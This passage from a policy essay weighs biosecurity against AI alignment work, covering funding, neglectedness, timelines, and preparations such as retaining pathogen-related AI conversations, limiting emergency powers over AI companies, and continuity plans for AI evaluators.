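The argument also applies at lower levels of AI risk. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, halving the chance of the pandemic would lower it by 0.05 percentage points, the same as cutting AI risk by one part in 200 through work on AI itself. The cut in AI risk sounds much easier, but nobody knows what either would cost. Alignment researchers disagree about which of their methods work, whereas an engineer can measure how many particles a respirator stops. The comparison also leaves out the direct benefits of preventing a pandemic, which anyone choosing between the two fields should include.

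### Neglectedness, skills and time

Funders care less about the size of a problem than about what another person or another million dollars would achieve, which depends partly on how many people already work on it. 80,000 Hours estimates in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. A grantmaker's rough count in 2026 was about 160 people working full-time to reduce existential risk from biology. By that measure, biosecurity is more neglected. 80,000 Hours concludes the opposite because it also considers the much larger professions of public health and biodefence, whose members mostly work on ordinary outbreaks or known weapons. Both ways of counting are reasonable, because those professions provide laboratories, laws and trained staff that specialists in existential risk can use, but do not do the specialists' work.

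Money for biosecurity is becoming less scarce. 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic funding for pandemic prevention at about $1 billion and total spending on the worst pandemics at probably under $10 billion. In October 2026 the British government committed £100 million to a laboratory for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million, but Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that this will come as credits and model access rather than cash, so it will not pay salaries. Scharfman and Strahle expect a great deal of new philanthropic money for biosecurity and think the field lacks teams to use it. If they are right, an able person who moved into biosecurity would now add more than a donor could. Some important offices are also very small. The unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention has four staff and $2.2 million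 a year, so one more employee would increase its staff by a quarter.

Whether that person should move depends on their skills. An expert on the inner workings of neural networks would probably use little of that knowledge making respirators, and a virologist would probably use little of theirs in alignment research. The choice is harder for managers, engineers and policy specialists, because both fields want them. Biosecurity needs many people without a background in biology to design equipment or run monitoring systems, so it would compete with AI governance for recruits. Some jobs serve both fields, such as testing AI models for dangerous biological knowledge or keeping their weights secure.

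Short timelines weaken the indirect argument more than they weaken the case for preventing deaths. Suppose the chance of a survivable pandemic is 0.5% a year, that such a pandemic would raise AI risk by two percentage points, and that a programme to halve the chance of one takes two years to set up. If transformative AI is ten years away, the programme runs for eight years before the transition and lowers AI risk by 0.04 percentage points. If transformative AI is three years away, the programme runs for one year and lowers AI risk by 0.005 points. A pandemic just before the transition might do more damage, because governments would have less time to recover, but it would have to raise AI risk by 16 points instead of two to make up the difference.

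However, short timelines also reduce the value of alignment research that takes many years, and AI could increase the risk of an attack sooner. Short timelines favour work that people can finish quickly. For instance, governments can buy respirators now, while a new vaccine technology may take a decade.

The indirect risk is a reason for AI strategists to give biosecurity modestly more weight. A funder that already supports both fields could reasonably move some money towards defences against the deadliest pandemics, and count the effect on AI as an additional benefit. The argument is too uncertain to justify moving a productive alignment researcher into biology. It also depends on both s, the chance that a pandemic happens, and d, its effect on AI, and AI strategists are better placed to change d.

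### Preparing for the aftermath

Reducing d means preparing for the political and practical disorder that would follow a pandemic. With a 5% chance of a pandemic, cutting d from 2 points to 1.5 would save 0.025 points. That is half of what halving the chance of a pandemic would save, but it could cost far less. Some of these preparations would be worth making even if a pandemic made AI safer, because they would reduce the harm without giving up the benefits.

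AI companies could agree now to stop deleting conversations about dangerous pathogens as soon as health authorities report an unexplained outbreak. An independent body could hold encrypted copies and open them only under a court order. An attacker might have begun work a year before the outbreak, so companies would also need to routinely keep conversations flagged for biological risk for at least that long. If AI had helped the attacker, legislators would know which kind of system had failed and how. If it had not, a company could use the records to show that a supposedly leaked transcript was fake. The rule would reduce privacy somewhat, mostly for honest biologists, so it should cover as few conversations as possible. The records would not cover open-weight models run on private computers.

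A law could end any emergency control over an AI company after, say, 180 days unless the legislature voted to continue it. This would make it harder for a president to turn a temporary power over vaccine research into permanent control of the most capable AI. But an expiry date could also end good safety rules. Legislators could avoid this by applying it only to powers to direct a company's work or take it over, and putting requirements for testing and incident reports into ordinary law. They should also allow one short extension without a vote, since a severe pandemic could keep them from meeting.

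**Continuity plans for AI evaluators.** Suppose each specialist at a testing agency has a 30% chance of being absent at the height of a pandemic. A task that only one person can do then has a 30% chance of stopping. The chance falls to 9% with two trained people and to under 3% with three, provided they don't infect one another. Secure remote access and protective equipment would both reduce that risk. 80,000 Hours describes reusable respirators that typically remove 99% of particles, cost under $50 and keep for more than ten years, so an agency could equip 100 people for less than $5,000. The agency would also need an agreement with the health ministry about which biologists it could keep, and a rule that high-risk releases wait if testing stops. Setting the rule in advance would spare officials an argument during an emergency. These plans would keep AI developers from getting further ahead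 of evaluators.

The United States and China could make their alert channel for AI incidents useful in a pandemic by naming the officials responsible and their deputies, adding health and biosecurity staff, and testing the connection regularly. They could also agree that a first message should contain the pathogen's genome, what investigators do and do not know about its origin, and a request that the other side preserve laboratory and AI records. A government receiving the message would not have to trust it, but could check its claims before making a public accusation.

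In the earlier example, the six-month safety delay would remain in place if contact with China kept American officials' rating of the harm of coming second below 30. China has refused American calls in a crisis before, so scientists in both countries should also know whom to call if the official channel goes unanswered.
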